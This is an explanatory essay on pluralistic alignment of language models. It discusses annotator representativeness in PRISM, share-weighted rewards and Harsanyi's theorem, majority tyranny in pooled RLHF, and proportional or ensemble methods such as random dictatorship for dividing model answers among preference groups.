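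These shifts are weaker evidence of regional taste than they look. PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and Kirk and colleagues calculated the regional rankings without error margins. When they repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole dataset, the middle of the ranking changed considerably between samples. Some of the seven-place moves could therefore result from the small samples.

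Topics also changed the ranking. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower than on Chatbot Arena, whose visitors ask many more programming questions. Refusals may explain part of this, since they scored about nine points lower than other answers. But refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

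### Letting one group choose for everyone

The welfare experiment in PRISM tests how users are affected when a particular group chooses their model. Kirk and colleagues drew a group at random, let it pick its favourite of the 21 existing models, and calculated how well that model would suit the wider population. They did not train a model on each group's feedback.

A group's favourite was the model with the highest average rating. Kirk and colleagues averaged each person's ratings of a model before averaging across people, so someone with many conversations counted no more than anyone else. They then took the chosen model's average rating in four populations: the whole census-matched US sample, its non-male members, its non-white members and its members under 45. They repeated the draw many times to get a range of outcomes for each way of choosing the group.

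Kirk and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing people. Four drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole US sample. The others drew 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. They counted one method as better than another if it was at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare or higher, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. This test is demanding because a method with a higher average can still fail it.

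Larger representative groups appeared to do better than smaller ones. The invented example shows why size matters even when recruitment is fair. Under user shares, answer y has the highest average reward by a narrow margin. Ten randomly drawn users who chose by their average reward would pick y 38% of the time, about as often as x. A hundred would pick it about 73% of the time, and a thousand 99%.

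Making a group larger doesn't help if it still leaves people out. For example, a thousand members of type A would choose x every time. In PRISM, groups of 100 men left non-men worse off than representative groups of the same size did. They also produced worse results for the population as a whole, so any gain to men was smaller than the loss to others.

For the population as a whole, groups of 100 white people appeared to produce better results than representative groups, but non-white participants were worse off. White people made up most of the sample, so a gain for them could raise the average while a minority lost. A developer who looked only at average ratings would have preferred the all-white group.

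The all-white groups' higher average is still odd, because a large enough representative group would choose the model with the highest average rating in the population, and no other group could do better by that measure. The advantage must therefore come from chance errors that representative groups of 100 still make. For example, 100 white participants might identify the majority's favourite more reliably if their ratings varied less. The result is a reason to use larger representative groups, not evidence that excluding people generally improves the average.

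Kirk and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second measure of welfare, how often people choose a model over the others on the screen, and found similar results. This measure does not depend on whether people use the slider in the same way. In the US sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it appeared beside up to three others (chance would give 25% with four models). Its win rate could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once, so most people would have preferred some other model whichever one the group had picked.

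An answer that loses a comparison can still be acceptable, though. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt separately, and the participants accepted 65% of the answers. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three people who judged them. Chua and colleagues regard this as a consensus that picking a single winner hides. But if everyone had accepted 65% of answers at random, the figure would have been about 80%, so the result does not show agreement beyond people's general willingness to accept answers.

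PRISM's welfare experiment has several other limits. Its groups chose among 21 finished models, but training a model on a group's judgements can produce behaviour that none of the 21 offers. The participants were crowdworkers, and the US and British samples were too small to be representative on characteristics that the researchers did not measure. Participants also chose their own topics. If men and women talk about different things, an all-male group may pick a model that is good at men's topics, even if both sexes want the same kind of answer on any given topic. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment alone cannot separate differences in topic from differences in preference.

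*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) fine-tunes models on ratings from different demographic groups, which PRISM does not do. It uses 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people. The study also varies the rating scale, the method of combining disagreeing ratings and the training method. It finds that model behavior depends on both these technical choices and whose ratings are used, so two developers with the same annotators could end up with different models.

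### How much demographics reveal about preferences

A pool with too many men does not necessarily have the wrong mix of types. Suppose, though, that type A includes 55% of men and 35% of women, type B includes 25% of men and 45% of women, and type C includes 20% of each. If the users are half men and half women, the user shares are 45%, 35% and 20%, as in the invented example. A pool that is 89% male, like the OpenAssistant respondents from Discord, would instead be 53% A, 27% B and 20% C.

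A's share changes by about 8 percentage points, which is the 39-point excess of men multiplied by the 20-point difference between how often men and women belong to A. C's share stays the same because men and women belong to C equally often. With the user shares as weights, y wins, but with the pool's shares x wins by 6.0 to 5.5. A shift of only 3.4 points from B to A would have been enough to change the winner.

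Groups differ much more on some political questions than in this example. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples). Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. An all-Malay annotator pool would therefore show a large majority for the privileges, although respondents nationally were almost evenly split. Yet about a quarter of Malay respondents did not support the privileges, so ethnicity would be a poor way to assign individuals to types.

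Nationality has a similar weakness. Before they built Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, with samples that matched each population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One answer was balanced, two took opposite sides on a question of values, and one was a model's default. Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but every country had substantial groups who leaned towards each combination of traditional or secular values with security or self-expression. Recruiting in more countries may add types that were missing, but a country's average is a poor guide to any one annotator.

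The demographic evidence in PRISM is mostly about topics. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, gender, religion and birthplace predicted what people talked about. About 11% of the possible links were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women asked more about gender than men did. Differences in topic can change which annotator type supplies the most labels on a subject, but they don't show that two groups would prefer different answers to the same question.

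Kirk and colleagues found that men and women rated the same model differently even on the same topic, but the average scores of demographic groups differed very little. Individuals disagreed even when they had entered the same prompt. For example, fourteen people, seven of them religious, asked whether God exists, and their ratings of the answers varied widely. That group is too small to show how much of the disagreement came from religion.

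Demographics predict preferences to some extent, and how well depends on the subject. Matching the annotator pool to users on age, gender and ethnicity brings each type's share of the pool closer to its share of users only to the extent that those traits predict type. Other traits may matter just as much. All PRISM participants had chosen to do paid online tasks in their spare time, and 28% described themselves as very familiar with language models. If such people like shorter or more technical answers than other users do, a pool that matches the census will still contain too many of them.

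## Weighting by share: each person counts once, and the majority can always win

Even if a pool matches its users, a developer needs a reason to weight each group by its size. The usual reason is that every person should count equally. The developer can count either annotators or users, but in both cases adding up equal individual weights gives each group a weight proportional to its share.

### One person, one weight

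Suppose 100 people will use the model in the invented example: 45 of type A, 35 of type B and 20 of type C. If each person's reward has a weight of 1/100, A's reward function enters the sum 45 times, for a total weight of 0.45. Each type's weight is therefore its user share, and W is the average reward per person.

Weighting by share makes the result independent of how finely the mixture model divides people. If the model splits A into two types of 25% and 20% with the same reward function, they contribute 0.25 × 10 + 0.20 × 10 = 4.5 points to answer x, as A did before. Under equal weighting, the same split would raise the weight of A's members from a third to a half. Merging two types also leaves the share-weighted result unchanged if the merged type's reward function is the share-weighted average of the old ones. This is an advantage because the number of types is partly the developer's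 guess.

Counting each person once makes more sense for some labels than for others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes treating annotators as evidence from treating them as an authority, whose labels count because of who gives them. A pharmacist's label is better evidence than ten laypeople's on whether two drugs interact dangerously. Giving everyone the same say is more plausible for questions such as how blunt a chatbot should be, where there may be no expert to defer to. But annotators treated as an authority don't have to have equal say. The paper's example is jury learning, a 2022 method that models every annotator and lets the developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions.

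Share weights also suit annotator types better than they suit countries or age groups. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) studies unions in which each country sends one representative to vote. The weights that maximize total expected utility depend on each country's population and on how correlated its people's preferences are. Correlation matters because opposing preferences cancel. If 100 people all prefer the same answer by one point, their combined stake is 100 points. If each person is independently equally likely to prefer either answer by one point, the net stake is typically about 8 points. Members of an annotator type largely agree, so their combined stake grows in proportion to their number.

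### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

Wojtowicz and colleagues justify weighted sums with a theorem from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi was a utilitarian, but the theorem does not itself require equal weight per person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) makes it easy to see where the weights enter.

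The first premise is that individual and moral evaluations both follow expected utility theory, which lets us measure utility with gambles. If an outcome is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst, its utility for her is 0.6. The second premise is a Pareto principle. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

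Now take two people, Ann and Bob, and set the moral value at 1 when both get their best outcome and at 0 when both get their worst. Let w be the moral value when Ann gets her best outcome and Bob his worst, and v the value in the reverse case. To find the value of an outcome with utility a for Ann and b for Bob, compare two coin tosses:

- In the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both their worst outcome.
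- In the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob his worst outcome, and tails gives Bob b and Ann her worst.

Each person faces the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. The first is worth half the value we are looking for. The second is worth half of wa + vb, because giving a to Ann alone is as good as a chance a of an outcome worth w, and likewise for Bob. Therefore

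value = w a + v b

This is a weighted sum, but the argument doesn't determine w. Setting a and b to 1 shows that w and v add up to 1, but they could still be 0.99 and 0.01. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that in Harsanyi's 1955 version, which uses a weaker Pareto principle, the weights need not be positive.

The scales are also arbitrary. If we double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight, the sum stays the same, so "equal weights" means nothing until we can compare Ann's scale with Bob's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore add a Principle of Impartiality, under which an outcome becomes neither better nor worse when people trade levels of well-being. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally well off in their best outcomes and equally well off in their worst. Swapping their places then makes no moral difference, so their weights are equal (w = v = ½). With 100 people on a common scale, everyone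 gets 1/100. Equal weights depend on this moral premise and on the assumption that we can compare different people's well-being.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining a rational, sympathetic observer with an equal chance of being anyone, who would rank prospects by the average of everyone's utilities. According to *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thought that this required no further ethical postulate. But the equal chance already assumes impartiality, since an observer who was twice as likely to be Ann as Bob would give Ann twice the weight.

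Applying the proof to a shared chatbot raises another problem. The coin tosses assume that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob, such as her best with his worst, but people who share a model get the same answers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless because ethics can consider merely possible cases. They add that the original theorem holds without it, though the weights may not be unique. For example, if Ann and Bob scored all the available answers identically, every pair of weights would produce the same ranking.

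Giving each person equal weight does not settle how much each unit of well-being should count. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being directly. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with ten units and another with none have 3.16, although total well-being is the same. A unit of well-being now adds more to the sum when it goes to someone who is worse off, even though each person still has the same weight.

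### How a majority can win every time

Share weights lead to majority tyranny most easily when everyone uses one model, the same people form the majority on every question, and the rule picks a single best answer. Suppose a population splits 60/40 on each of ten questions and everyone cares equally about all of them. If the same people make up the 60% every time, the other 40% lose on all ten questions.

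If a person's side on one question is unrelated to their side on the next, the majorities are cross-cutting. Everyone then wins six of the ten questions on average, and a given person has about a 0.01% chance of losing all ten. Average satisfaction is the same in both populations, because 60% of people get their way on each question, but cross-cutting majorities spread the losses widely instead of concentrating them on the same people.

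Even when different people make up the majority on each question, some people are in the minority every time. Gârbacea describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, and who gets a model that is wrong for them in all three respects. If each question split users 60/40 and the splits were unrelated, 6.4% of users would be in this position, compared with 40% if the same people were in the minority each time.

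A mixture model with a few annotator types fits well only if people who agree on one question tend to agree on others, so a good fit is a warning sign that disagreements are not cross-cutting. Types can still form different alliances on different questions. Among the users in the invented example, no type has a majority. Types B and C outvote A on x versus y, while A and B outvote C on y versus z. In the annotator pool, A has 70% and wins every vote.

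Ordinary training comes close to picking a single best answer even when it isn't set up to do so. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate the optimal trained model when a fraction p of the population prefers one of two answers. If both answers start out equally likely, the odds of the majority's answer become (p/(1 − p)) to the power β, where β again sets how strongly rewards change the probabilities. With β = 10, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time for an 80/20 split and 98.3% for a 60/40 split. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose settings equivalent to a β between 10 and 100, although real training may not reach the theoretical optimum.

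There is a case for letting the majority win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that when a majority prefers an answer, the model should return it. On a single question with equal stakes, any other answer would disappoint more people. The argument is weaker over a long series of questions, because the same minority could lose every time and get nothing in return. The paper also recommends rules that involve chance, so that a model can reflect disagreement.

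### When strong preferences protect a minority

A weighted sum of rewards differs from a vote because it counts how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose a 40% minority prefers one answer by m points and the 60% majority prefers the other by M points. The minority's answer wins if 0.4m is greater than 0.6M, which means m is more than 1.5 times M, whereas in a vote it would lose regardless of m.

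Smaller minorities need stronger preferences to outweigh the majority. The last column shows the limit if every type scores answers from 0 to 10, so no preference can exceed ten points.

| Minority's share | Stake needed, relative to the majority's | Strongest majority preference it could match |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 times | 6.7 points |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 4.3 points |
| 20% | 4 times | 2.5 points |
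| 10% | 9 times | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 99 times | 0.1 points |

Suppose 10% of users rely on screen readers and lose six points when an answer contains a table, while everyone else gains half a point. Plain text wins by 0.60 to 0.45, although 90% of users would have voted for tables. Adding up points this way protects the minority when the majority hardly cares, but not when both sides care deeply, as they may on religious questions. The sum also includes a majority's strong feelings about what other people should read.

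Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study how often a minority wins under this kind of averaging. They examine a proposal to average people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. With two groups, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, even if everyone reports honestly, and it does worse as the groups disagree more.

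For example, suppose pairs of chatbot answers differ in brevity and warmth, in all proportions equally often. The 60% majority cares only about brevity, the 40% minority cares only about warmth, and both care equally strongly. The minority wins when the difference in warmth is more than 1.5 times the difference in brevity, which happens in 37% of disputes. If the minority instead mainly wants long answers and cares a little over half as much about warmth, it wins only about a quarter of disputes. If it wants only long answers, both groups have the same stake in every dispute, so the minority never wins.

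Feffer and colleagues find that when groups report their preferences strategically, there may be no stable outcome in which each group sticks to one report. When such an outcome exists, the majority wins every dispute, so a minority cannot count on exaggeration to make up for its size.

A minority may also have several other types against it. With user shares as weights, type C's eight-point preference for z over y counts for 1.6 points, but A and B's combined preference for y counts for 2.3. C would have to prefer z by more than 11.5 points for z to win, which is impossible on a ten-point scale.

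The data must also contain some measure of intensity, which is hard to compare between people. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains, researchers can estimate the margin of a preference from PRISM's slider ratings. Community Alignment records only which of four answers a person liked best, not how they ranked the other three. Pooled training on such choices mostly discards intensity, and so loses the protection that a weighted sum offers.

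### What pooled training does to a small type

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the pooled reward function must be from a type's own. Write φ for the parameters of the pooled function and φ_u for those of type u's function. Then

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

Here η(u) is the type's label share, D is a limit on the size of the features that describe an answer, and ε measures how distinctive the type's preferences are. The minimum mismatch grows as the type's share shrinks.

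The factor 1 − η(u) is easiest to understand with two types. Suppose 20% of the labels come from people who choose the shorter answer 90% of the time, and the rest from people who choose it 10% of the time. The shorter answer wins 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26% of the comparisons, which is 64 percentage points from the minority's rate but only 16 from the majority's. Each distance is the 80-point gap between the types times the other type's share. A small change in the parameters changes a Bradley–Terry probability only slightly, so a large gap in probability implies a minimum gap in the parameters. The factor 4D is a cautious limit on this rate of change. A limit of D/2 would also be valid and would make the bound eight times higher.

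The proof assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in the features, and a pooled function that reproduces the mixture's win rates exactly, which a single Bradley–Terry function generally cannot do, as the three-answer example showed. The bound also covers a type only if it is the furthest from some other type. Between x and y, type A picks x 99% of the time, type C 27% and type B 0.1%. C lies between the other two, so the bound does not cover C, the smallest type, but it does cover A, the largest. Chakraborty and colleagues use "minority" for the most distant type, which need not be the smallest.

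Two reward functions with different parameters can still rank the same answer first, so different parameters do not necessarily lead to a worse answer. A second theorem, about the trained model, therefore gives a lower bound on how much a type loses by sharing a model instead of having its own. This bound also grows with 1 − η(u).

Their first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. Simulated annotators supplied the preferences. Of these, 80% wanted positive reviews and did not care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and did not care about tone. After ordinary training with a single reward function, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

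The two groups' wishes were compatible, since a review can be both positive and short. With share weights on the rewards, the minority should have decided the length, because the majority barely cared about it. Even pooled labels should have contained some preference for brevity. Between two equally positive reviews, the indifferent 80% would split evenly, so the shorter one would win 60% of the time. Between two reviews of equal length, the more positive one would win 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these rates into reward differences of 0.4 points for length and 2.2 for tone. If longer reviews could be slightly more positive, training might easily have favored them, though the experiment does not establish that this was the cause.

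A second experiment varied the groups' sizes. GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes, and the researchers fitted a single reward function with Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often this function correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column averages the two accuracies, weighted by the groups' shares.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average by share |
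|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss had already occurred at 2:1, where the reward function predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. This is expected if the groups often want opposite things, because the pooled prediction follows the majority's preferences once the majority is clearly larger. The share-weighted average is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who looked only at that average would miss the minority's loss.

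The loss carried over to the trained model's answers. At 1:1, across three pairs of groups, GPT-4 judged that the trained model suited the second group's tastes better than the original model did in 52% to 54% of comparisons. At 10:1, this fell to 45% to 46%, so the minority would have been better off with the original model. With only 50 prompts, chance could explain a drop this large in any one pair, but it occurred in all three.

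These are early results with small models and simulated people, and later work supports them only in part. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), which tested DPO separately on majority and minority preferences, comes closest to confirming them. As training continued, the reward margin (the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one) rose for majority preferences but was negative and kept falling for minority preferences.

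*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, with 56.2% accuracy for the group it calls the majority and 40% to 41% for two minorities. But each of the three groups had 20 simulated raters, so the experiment does not show an effect of group size.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses the film-review task again, with minorities of 1% to 20%, but compares against MaxMin-RLHF, the method Chakraborty and colleagues propose for protecting the worst-served type, rather than against pooled training. When the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF dropped by 12%. That method's objective does not include shares, so the score probably dropped because a smaller group supplies fewer judgements from which to learn its reward function. A developer who gives a tiny type more weight may therefore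 be relying more on a poor estimate of what its members want.

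## Dividing the answers in proportion to share

A majority gets its preferred answer every time only if the model always gives the same answer. A model can instead vary its answers in proportion to each type's share, so that a type with 20% of the people gets its preferred answer about 20% of the time. This doesn't require adding up rewards to pick a single answer.

### From a near-tie to a proportional rule

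Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, begin with a case where slightly more than half the annotators prefer one answer and the rest prefer the other. Unrestrained RLHF gives the first answer every time, and so does Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats by majority. If a few annotators change their minds, both methods give the second answer every time instead.

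Real training is less abrupt because it penalizes drift from the starting model. By the formula from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained on a 51/49 split gives the majority's answer between 60% and 98% of the time over the usual range of β, so a nearly even division of answers describes some training runs much better than others.

Kim and colleagues propose an axiom, population-proportional alignment, that rules out such outcomes. Let w_i be the share of annotators whose favourite is answer i, and let π_i be the probability that the model gives that answer. The axiom requires

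π_i / w_i ≥ α for every answer i

where α is greater than zero. If α is 1, every group gets exactly its share. If α is 0.5, every group gets at least half its share. The axiom considers only favourites, so a group gets no credit when the model gives its second choice.

A random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and gives that person's favourite, satisfies the axiom perfectly. But it needs to know people's favourites, and pairwise comparisons don't always reveal them. The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose therefore uses a substitute. For each answer i, it finds u_i, the lowest support that the answer gets against any rival, and sets

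π_i = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M)

where M is the number of answers. In the example with types A, B and C, suppose annotators always choose the answer they prefer. With the pool shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the calculation is:

| Answer | Support against x | Support against y | Support against z | u | Probability | Share with this favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 70% | 70% | 0.7 | 63.6% | 70% |
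| y | 30% | – | 90% | 0.3 | 27.3% | 20% |
| z | 30% | 10% | – | 0.1 | 9.1% | 10% |

Answer y gets more than B's share because members of C also prefer it to x. The other two answers each get 91% of their supporters' share, so α is 0.91. With the user shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, the same rule gives y 46% of the time, although only 35% of users like it best. The rule therefore somewhat favours compromise answers, unlike a random dictatorship.

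### What pairwise data reveal about shares

Anyone whose favourite is y must prefer y to x. Only 30% of the pool does, so at most 30% can have y as their favourite. Each u_i is an upper limit of this kind. The three limits add up to 110%, so dividing each by 1.1 gives probabilities that add up to 100%. Since no group's share exceeds its limit, each group gets at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of its share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone.

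However, the ceilings do not determine the shares. In a different pool, 60% could rank the answers x, y, z, 10% x, z, y, and 30% y, z, x. Every pair would split as before, but z would be nobody's favourite. An algorithm given only the splits must treat both pools alike, so it cannot give z a tenth of the replies in one and none in the other. Linking each person's judgements would distinguish the pools, because 10% of people in the first prefer z to both x and y, while nobody in the second does.

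The ambiguity gets worse with more answers. Suppose there are ten, and annotators split evenly on every pair. The data give no reason to favour any answer, so the safest policy gives each one 10% of the time. But half the annotators might rank one answer first while the other half rank it last. Its supporters would then get their answer 10% of the time instead of 50%, a fifth of their share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no algorithm using pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share.

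Proportionality also conflicts with a principle that many voting theorists accept, which is that a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer by majority, should always win. If 60% of a population prefers one of two answers and 40% prefers the other, the majority's answer is given every time under this principle, so α is zero. A developer therefore has to give up either proportionality or the Condorcet principle.

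Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable compromise that multiplies each u_i by exp(s × u_i) before rescaling. Setting s to 0 gives the proportional rule above. As s grows, the model's answers concentrate on the one with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the example, setting s to 5 raises x to 94% and cuts y to 5% and z to less than 1%.

Annotators can gain little by lying under the proportional rule. Members of C could pretend to prefer x to y, which would lower y's ceiling from 30% to 20% and raise z from 9.1% to 10% of replies, but no lie would gain them more than that. Lying can have a much larger effect under Borda count, the voting rule that pooled training follows. Kim and colleagues give an example in which 45% of annotators change the winner from their second choice to their favourite by ranking a strong rival last.

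### Experiments with films and a small language model

The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. In each of 50 runs, the researchers drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons and used them to decide how often to recommend each film. They measured how often people preferred the recommendation to a randomly chosen film (the win rate) and the fraction of its due that the worst-served group received (α).

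They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and compared the result with ordinary DPO. One test asked about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators. Two others used 52,000 general prompts and a population split 80/20 between two groups. In the first of these, one group wanted explanations for a schoolchild and the other wanted them for a PhD student. In the second, one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate answers. The language model's win rate is measured against the same model before fine-tuning.

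| Test | Win rate, proportional rule | α, proportional rule | Win rate, standard method | α, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.9% | 0.49 | 77.8% | 0 |
| Colours | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The standard method is RLHF for the films and DPO for the rest. Nash learning did about as well as RLHF on films, with a win rate of 77.1% and an α of zero. Raising s moved the proportional rule steadily towards the RLHF result. On colours, too, a higher s raised the win rate and lowered α.

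A win rate counts how many people approve of each answer, so a method that sometimes gives a minority's favourite must score lower than one that always gives the most popular answer. The film result therefore shows only that the proportional recommendations were worse by a majority standard.

Kim and colleagues' 20 ceilings on the film shares average 0.189, so they add up to 378%, nearly four times the total of the true shares, though Kim and colleagues consider them reasonably tight. Ceilings with that total guarantee each group only about 26% of its share. The worst-served group actually got 49%, which is still far from proportional.

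The language-model results are weaker and fall well short of the theory. With two answers to a prompt, the ceilings equal the shares, so the rule should be exactly proportional and α should be 1, but it was 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style. If the worst-served group was the 20% minority, it got its kind of answer about 3% of the time for expertise and 10% for style. Ordinary DPO was almost as proportional on expertise. Kim and colleagues suspect noise from GPT-4.1, which also classified the model's answers, and the penalty for drifting from the original model may have contributed. They describe the experiments as initial evidence.

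### Reproducing disagreement with several reward functions

A developer can also preserve disagreement in the reward model itself. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with an ensemble of functions whose weights add up to one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the fraction of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer x to y, the functions that score x higher must have 70% of the weight.

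The developer then trains a separate model on each function. The developer can consult all the models and show the user a range of answers or a consensus, or choose the model that fits a preference the user has stated. A third option is to draw a model at random according to the weights, which divides the replies among the points of view.

A calibrated ensemble does not guarantee that each type gets its share. In the example, the reward functions of A, B and C, weighted 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, form a perfectly calibrated ensemble, but so do the functions for the imaginary pool in which z is nobody's favourite. Drawing from the first ensemble gives z a tenth of the time, while drawing from the second never does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recover the true preferences from anonymous comparisons, and they aim for any ensemble that reproduces the splits.

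An ensemble can be small even if the pool is huge. If a developer draws 25 annotators at random and gives each one's reward function the same weight, the ensemble will typically miss the true split by ten percentage points or less, as an opinion poll of 25 people would. Halpern and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the number of functions needed depends only on the error the developer accepts. But they also prove that if P differs from NP, as is widely conjectured, no efficient algorithm can find a perfect ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with known splits.

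Their practical method therefore builds the ensemble one function at a time, fitting each new function to the splits that the existing ones still get wrong. In their tests, these ensembles matched annotators' splits more closely than the best possible single reward function. A single function has to rank one response above the other in each pair, so it misses a 70/30 split by at least 30 points.

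Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove extreme reward functions without losing too much calibration. They score each function by how often it disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. In the example, A's function disagrees 23% of the time, B's 50% and C's 77%. A cutoff of three times the lowest rate would remove C's. The filter is meant to exclude views that most annotators would strongly reject, but the score measures how unusual a view is, not how harmful. The filter can therefore remove small types that the ensemble should represent.

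### What a random draw can cost

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under a random dictatorship, provided the developer fixes each person's chance of selection in advance. They also prove that the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single model that varies its answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as a random choice among separate models, or as close to it as the developer likes.

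They also prove that every random dictatorship, whatever its selection probabilities, can lose almost all the achievable welfare, again measured against a coin toss. For example, suppose half the users want a formal tone and half want a casual one, and each user gains ten points from getting the tone they want. Everyone also gains one point if the answer cites its sources. Only the formal candidate cites sources for half the queries, and only the casual one does for the other half.

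Always picking the answer with sources would give everyone half a point more per query than a coin toss, and each user would still get their preferred tone half the time. But whoever the lottery selects chooses by tone, which matters to them ten times as much as sources. Sources then appear in only half the answers, so the lottery does no better than a coin toss and nobody gets the extra half point. This loss would disappear if the model could write a sourced answer in either tone, as a chatbot often can.

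Random dictatorship can also do harm because it ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier case of tables and screen readers, the weighted sum protects the 10% who use screen readers, but random dictatorship produces tables 90% of the time, which is worse on average than a coin toss. It would produce tables just as often if those users lost sixty points from them instead of six.

Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for such losses in four datasets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers, and found only limited ones. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what was good but differed over how much it mattered. Opinions were more opposed in the car and chatbot data, but neither dataset combined a minority with strong preferences and a majority with weak ones, which causes the worst losses. When people chose consistently,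 welfare varied least from person to person under the random dictatorship, although some chatbot annotators were still worse off than with a coin toss.

These results are reassuring about typical questions, but less so about rare needs. The chatbot data describe answers by only 15 features, which might not cover problems such as tables that a screen reader can't handle. Wojtowicz and colleagues had only 19 participants in the food dataset. They also inferred the strength of preferences from pairwise choices, which hardly distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

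Even without a disaster, a minority user still gets the majority's answer most of the time. Under a random dictatorship weighted by pool share, a member of C gets x in 70% of replies and z in 10%. The lottery doesn't depend on who is asking, so 90% of the z answers go to people who would prefer a different one. If users had the same shares as the pool, 54% of replies would be the user's favourite, compared with 70% if the model always gave x.

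Answers can also be divided in proportion across a set of questions, instead of by a lottery on each one. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies this with two types, one larger than the other. When their preferences are nearly opposite, averaging, Borda count and a third common rule all leave the minority with almost nothing. One of the paper's tests counts only the pairs on which the types disagree, because otherwise answers that everybody wanted would count as wins for the minority. If a population split 60/40 on ten questions, proportionality would give the minority four of them. A planned division could give it the four it cares about most, while a lottery would choose them at random.

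For some questions, a model should not divide its answers in proportion to share. If 5% of annotators preferred an answer with a dangerous drug dose, a proportional model would give that answer in one reply out of twenty. Halpern and colleagues accept that a shared standard may suit safety questions, and their case for diverse answers is strongest for creative work, where a person who asks many times may want variety.

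### Giving each user their own type's answer

If the developer can tell which type a user belongs to, the model can always give that user their type's favourite answer. The table compares the rewards, and its last row weights them by pool share.

| Type | Always x | Random dictatorship | Own type's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8.3 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 3.7 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 |

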